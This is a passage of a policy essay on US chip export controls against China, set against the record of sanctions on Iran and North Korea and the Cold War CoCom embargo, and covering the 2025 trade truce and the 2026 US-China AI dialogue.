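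On this argument, the United States can slow down without risking its lead only if China slows down too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei therefore asks Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

Suppose American developers are nine months ahead and work at half speed for a year to make their systems safer. If Chinese developers continue at full speed, the lead shrinks to three months. If the controls keep them at half speed too, the Americans can do this safety work and still be nine months ahead.

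In the newsletter *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A government that expected to fall permanently behind might take more risks to catch up. Amodei's plan also depends on the United States using its lead to be cautious. Rendall and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier version of the argument by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, and note that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people want.

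The evidence so far supports that objection. When Trump and Xi met in September 2026, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He treated caution as a threat to the American lead, whereas Amodei hopes the lead will allow the United States to be cautious. Controls alone do not commit the United States to slowing down, though the legislation Amodei wants would help to do so by limiting the pace of American developers.

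### Retaliation and the truce

The clearest test of how the two governments react to each other came in autumn 2025, over the Affiliates Rule and rare earths. BIS issued the rule on 29 September. Ten days later China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. It planned to judge applications case by case when the goods were for making advanced chips. China's claim to authority over goods made abroad closely resembled the American foreign direct product rules. The day after China's announcement, Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods.

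This apparent spiral lasted only three weeks. On 30 October Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and the two sides agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule and the October rare-earth measures for a year. That returned them roughly to where they had been in September. The 2022 chip controls remained in place, as did the narrower rare-earth licensing that China had introduced in April 2025 in response to American tariffs.

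Jervis's model fits this episode only in part. Chinese officials probably did not draft such an elaborate scheme in ten days, so they may well have had it ready as a bargaining tool. Each government showed that it could hurt the other, and the two then made a deal to drop their threats. Fear may have made that deal possible, because both had seen how much harm the next round would do.

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, most recently in Shenzhen on 19 November, where they agreed to extend the truce beyond its expiry in January, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens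 his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from the three summits, while Xi had strengthened his position in the world.

The November rule on remote access took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, which gave Xi an obvious occasion to retaliate. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding, a brief hug and an appeal from Xi to "manage differences". Beijing does not appear to have responded to the rule by early December with anything like its rare-earth controls.

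That counts against the idea that every new control sets off another round of escalation, though two weeks is a short test. The rule's grace period for existing data centres runs until February, so it has barely affected Chinese companies yet. Washington had also loosened its chip policy earlier in the truce, which may have contributed to the good relations of 2026.

### Talks on AI

In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, and planned the next round of talks for November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The American side calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

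On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. Five days later BIS released the remote-access rule and said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Bessent's department was therefore working on both the dialogue and the restrictions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi still called at Shenzhen for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control.

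Mallaby said that a China deprived of chips would obviously not collaborate on stopping the spread of dangerous AI. Beijing's agreement to the dialogue while most of the controls were still in force weakens that claim. The dialogue does not yet show whether he or McGuire is right about what China would do under a real agreement. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. Exchanging test methods and reporting accidents are useful even to governments that intend to race, so China's willingness to do so does not show whether it intends to race.

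Retaliation has therefore produced a bargain so far, but it covers only trade and the newest restrictions and leaves the older chip controls in place. The bargain depends on each side being able to hurt the other, since China needs American chip technology and American manufacturers need Chinese rare earths. Both governments are funding efforts to end that dependence, China through its own chip industry and the United States through mines and magnet factories. If they succeed, each will have less to lose from the next exchange of restrictions and less reason to end it within weeks.

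## What sanctions on Iran and North Korea show

Iran and North Korea both expanded their nuclear programmes while other governments used sanctions, such as bans on trade and banking, to try to stop them. The two cases suggest an argument against the chip controls. Outside pressure can turn a technical project into a matter of national pride and survival, making it hard for leaders to give up. If the controls do the same to China's AI programme, the programme will be harder to restrain.

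Few writers on AI make this argument explicitly. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Those on international security mostly discuss arms races, deterrence and the control of key materials, rather than how states react to sanctions. The closest lesson comes from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. According to one of the works Hatz reviewed, the Soviet Union rejected the proposal because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

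Supporters of controls use nuclear comparisons too. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Governments would license sales, record where each chip goes and send inspectors to check that it is still there. Current US controls are meant to keep chips from China, but this proposal is mainly meant to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states. Hendrycks and colleagues hope China would guard its own chips in the same way.

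### Iran's centrifuges

Iran began its nuclear programme in the 1980s, long before the UN imposed sanctions over it. By 2002 it was secretly building a plant at Natanz to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The plant does this with fast-spinning cylinders called centrifuges. Most power stations need uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, while bombs usually need about 90%.

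The first seven years of UN sanctions are the best evidence from Iran that pressure backfires. When the Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006, Iran had a few hundred centrifuges. By late 2013 it had installed about 19,000, about half of which were enriching uranium. Its leaders presented the nuclear programme as a national achievement and set aside a day each April to celebrate it.

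But the harshest sanctions came only in 2012, when the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States penalised foreign banks that handled the payments. Iran's oil exports roughly halved. In 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get the sanctions eased, and in July 2015 his government reached a deal with the United States and five other powers. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to at most 3.67%, with at most 5,060 centrifuges, and to keep no more than 300 kg of it, in return for relief from most of the sanctions over its nuclear programme. Washington also dropped its earlier demand that Iran stop enriching altogether, so sanctions alone may not have been enough to produce the deal.

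President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. The evidence showed that Iran was still complying, as the political scientist Nicholas Miller notes in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019). Iran kept to the limits for another year and then began to break them. It started enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. According to international inspectors, by June 2025 it had 440.9 kg of uranium at 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

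Iran also faced pressures other than sanctions in those years. It began enriching uranium to 20% weeks after gunmen killed its leading nuclear scientist, and to 60% days after an explosion at Natanz. It blamed Israel for both attacks. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025, and UN sanctions came back into force that September. The United States and Iran were at war in 2026, and diplomacy over the conflict was still going on in September of that year.

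Iran expanded its nuclear programme under sanctions until 2013, cut it back when that brought relief, and expanded it again when compliance no longer brought relief. Its behaviour therefore followed the rewards for restraint more closely than the severity of the sanctions.

### North Korea's tests

North Korea also sought nuclear weapons before any country punished it for doing so. Miller and Narang (2018), in *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds*, trace its first requests for Soviet and Chinese help to the early 1960s. The Soviet Union and China both refused to help with weapons, though Moscow trained North Korean nuclear scientists. At the end of the 1970s, North Korea decided to build its own reactor at Yongbyon. It chose a design that needed neither enriched uranium nor heavy water, to depend as little as possible on foreign suppliers.

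In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, whose spent fuel could yield plutonium for weapons. That October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework instead. North Korea froze its work at the site, and the United States promised fuel oil, help in acquiring two power reactors, and progress towards lifting sanctions and normal relations. The freeze lasted eight years. But the United States delivered oil late, fell behind on the reactors and lifted few sanctions, while North Korea secretly began work on enriching uranium. The agreement broke down after the United States accused North Korea of this enrichment work in October 2002.

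North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006 and cited American hostility and sanctions as its reasons. That test yielded less than one kiloton, the second, in 2009, between two and eight, and the sixth, in September 2017, well over 100. By then UN sanctions banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron and seafood, and a ban on textile exports followed later that month. A government's stated reasons for a test are weak evidence of its motives, and Miller and Narang think North Korea mainly wanted to deter an invasion.

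*Stopping North Korea, Inc.* (2016) concluded that sanctions had in some ways made North Korea better at procurement. For the paper, John Park and Jim Walsh interviewed people who had worked for the country's state trading companies. As the trade grew riskier, these companies paid higher fees, which attracted more capable Chinese middlemen. The companies also moved staff to China, where they could buy through ordinary commercial channels.

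Chip smugglers may respond the same way, since tighter controls let them charge more. However, North Korea needed only a limited number of parts for a small arsenal and could afford to overpay. A Chinese company that wants to compete at the frontier of AI needs hundreds of thousands of chips, so high prices and unreliable supplies hurt it more.

### Which states sanctions stop

In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), the political scientist Scott Sagan gives three explanations. A government may fear an enemy, scientists and officers may lobby for a programme that benefits them, or leaders may see the bomb as the mark of a modern and independent state. Sanctions could strengthen any of these motives, because they can look like preparation for an attack, bring money and influence to the people who replace foreign parts, and make it humiliating to give in. Sagan's explanations make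 a backlash plausible but do not show how often one happens.

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp argues that small teams with fairly basic tools can build centrifuges good enough to make bomb fuel. If he is right, export controls may delay a determined state, but stopping it for good depends on reducing its desire for a bomb.

Others think pressure has worked better than it appears. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) combines statistics on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 with a new dataset of American nuclear sanctions. It finds that states that depended heavily on the United States became less likely to start nuclear weapons programmes after Congress passed laws in the late 1970s that made the threat of sanctions credible. According to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile from around the time the article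 came out, nearly a dozen countries started such programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple had done so since.

Sanctions have a much worse record against programmes that already exist. Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, counts three successes in 22 cases, or about 14%. In a roundtable on the book (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), Matthew Fuhrmann explains that this figure misleads because it leaves out countries that the threat of sanctions kept from starting a programme, just as a count of ticketed drivers leaves out those who obey the speed limit to avoid a fine.

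Suppose 20 governments want nuclear weapons, but 16 of them depend too much on American trade or protection to risk losing it. Once the threat of sanctions is credible, those 16 never start a weapons programme. The other four start anyway and continue after the United States sanctions them. Sanctions have then failed in every case where the United States imposed them, yet the threat has prevented 80% of the programmes. Someone who studied only those four might also conclude that sanctions made them defiant, when they were the most determined from the beginning.

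This selection problem applies to Iran and North Korea. Both began their nuclear programmes before they faced sanctions over them, and neither depended much on the United States. Sanctions may still have hardened their resolve, but their defiance does not show that, because governments this determined would probably have defied sanctions anyway.

South Korea and Taiwan both depended on the United States and misjudged the risk of being punished for seeking nuclear weapons. They started their programmes before the US sanctions laws of the 1970s. In 1976 South Korea dropped its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, after Washington threatened to withhold reactor finance and put the wider alliance in doubt. Taiwan gave up similar work under American pressure later that decade, and closed its programme for good in 1988 after a senior scientist fled to the United States with evidence.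 Both countries relied on American military protection and valued it more than a bomb they had not yet built.

Highsmith (2023), in *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?*, notes that the United States has not had to sanction a partner government for seeking nuclear weapons since India and Pakistan tested theirs in 1998. That fits Miller's theory, but we would also see this if most partners did not want nuclear weapons.

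The reviewers in the roundtable raise other explanations for the decline in new programmes. Julia Macdonald points out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group began restricting exports at about the same time as the American laws, so their effects are hard to separate. Fuhrmann wonders how much of the decline was due to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, though Miller's result holds after accounting for membership. Jayita Sarkar stresses the exceptions, such as Pakistan, whose programme Washington largely ignored while it needed Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Miller's evidence still makes a good case that threats deter dependent states, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

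### From uranium to chips

That finding offers little support for the chip controls. China does not rely on the United States for its defence, and its AI industry was already large in 2022. The United States has also imposed the controls rather than only threatened them. In these three respects, China looks more like the 22 cases in which sanctions usually failed than like South Korea or Taiwan.

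Trade can give a government leverage, because the government can threaten to cut it off. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) argues that sanctions do more harm to a state with a civilian nuclear industry, which is one reason few such states go on to build bombs. Chinese companies' reliance on Nvidia could have given Washington similar leverage, but Washington used up much of it by cutting off the best chips, which also encouraged China to depend less on the United States.

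However, leverage is only useful to a government that wants something in return. The United States and its partners told Iran which nuclear activities to limit, and Iran got relief when it limited them. Washington has never said what China would have to do to get the 2022 chip controls lifted. Richard Nephew, a former American sanctions official quoted in Miller's CNAS commentary, argues that sanctioned states have little reason to change course if they come to believe there is "almost nothing that they can do" to satisfy the other side. Miller argues that Washington made its own promises less credible when it backed the overthrow of Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, eight years after he gave up his weapons programmes.

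The chip controls therefore give China no reason to limit its AI programme. Supporters can accept this because they want to deny China compute, which does not require its leaders' agreement.

Washington has sometimes eased parts of the controls in exchange for Chinese concessions, but not for restraint in AI. According to Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), it allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 and of chip-design software to resume in 2025, reportedly in exchange for easier access to Chinese minerals. They warn that such trades undermine the aim of weakening China's armed forces.

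Chips also have a vast civilian market. Iran could have bought reactor fuel from Russia, so its centrifuge programme had few customers apart from the state. Chinese companies want AI chips for search engines, online shops and factories, whatever their government thinks about the race. The controls therefore hurt a much larger part of the economy than a ban on nuclear equipment does. They also give Chinese chipmakers many paying customers.

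China is also far richer, with an economy at least 30 times the size of Iran's. North Korea, one of the poorest countries in the world, built a thermonuclear weapon under sanctions, but that does not make China certain to overcome a chip embargo, because a bomb is a fixed target and the best AI chips keep improving. A bomb design from the 1940s can still destroy a city, so a country that builds one 60 years late is still a nuclear power. A company that matches today's best AI chips in 2032 will probably be several generations behind. Kemp's case against supply controls depends on old, simple centrifuges being good enough, and old chips rarely are in a race for the frontier.

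Iran's enriched uranium will remain usable for centuries, while an AI chip becomes obsolete within several years. A country that loses access to new chips therefore keeps falling behind unless it can make its own. This favours supporters of the controls, as long as the aim is to preserve a lead.

The advantage is smaller if the aim is to keep China from gaining a particular dangerous ability. Suppose an AI model needs 100 units of compute to learn how to find serious flaws in most software, and better algorithms halve that requirement every year. After three years it needs only 12.5 units, so a country with an eighth of the leader's compute could train such a model three years after the leader did. As with nuclear weapons, controls can only delay the spread of abilities of this kind.

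Nuclear controls also had support from both superpowers. Andrew Coe argues in the roundtable that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to stop the spread of nuclear weapons because each knew that if it armed its friends, the other would do the same. The work on the Baruch Plan that Hatz cites argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the two were vulnerable to each other and both gained from limiting the number of nuclear states. A similar regime for AI, such as the one Sebastian Mallaby proposes, would need China to help enforce it, but China is the main target of the current controls.

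### The Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc

A closer precedent is CoCom, the committee through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Like the chip controls, it was meant to keep a rival superpower behind in technology with civilian and military uses, and it depended on allies' cooperation.

It is hard to say whether the embargo worked. Lind and Mastanduno cite a Pentagon official who estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet theft and purchases had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, so officials seem to have been unsure how large the lead was, let alone how much the embargo had contributed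 to it.

The Soviet Union put great effort into getting around CoCom. In 1963 the KGB created a directorate to acquire Western technology, and by the early 1980s about 1,000 of its agents were stealing it around the world. But this did not produce a strong Soviet chip industry. Factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to try anything new. At one chemical plant, managers made their British supplier expand an instruction to open a valve, so that it told workers to use both hands and turn it three times.

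The Soviet case therefore gives little support to the claim that an embargo strengthens its target. Lind and Mastanduno think China will do better than the Soviet Union did because its companies face competition and are good at absorbing foreign technology. China makes about 80% of the world's exported solar cells and a similar share of its lithium-ion batteries. They suggest that the chip controls may even be improving China's technological capability. The chip production figures for 2026 do not support this so far, since Huawei makes only a small fraction of the AI compute that Nvidia does, but the countrywide chip controls have lasted only four years, compared with 45 for CoCom.

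US allies also weakened CoCom. Members could ask for exceptions, and by the 1970s there were thousands each year. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke the rules by selling milling machines that helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused at first, but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. The Soviet bloc then accounted for at most a tenth of members' trade. China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so their governments have more to lose from joining an embargo.

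Strict controls can also hurt the country that imposes them. Lewis argues in *H200* that tighter US rules on machine tools after the propeller affair drove American toolmakers out of business. Japanese competition had already weakened them, so the rules were probably not the only cause. The satellite industry is a more direct comparison with chips. After the United States tightened controls on satellite parts, foreign manufacturers redesigned their products to avoid American components, and the American share of the world market fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005.

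CoCom's restrictions also tended to expand. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States pressed its partners to restrict even ordinary personal computers. The chip controls have expanded several times since 2022, and Lind and Mastanduno expect a serious crisis with China to expand them further. Wider controls would make it harder for Washington to persuade Beijing that it is guarding only against military threats.

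Yet the superpowers reached agreements despite the CoCom embargo, including a 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. American diplomats sometimes wanted to relax the controls to encourage Soviet concessions on arms. By 1972 each side could destroy the other, which gave both a strong reason to negotiate whatever they thought of the trade rules. The United States and China do not yet agree that AI puts them in a comparable position.
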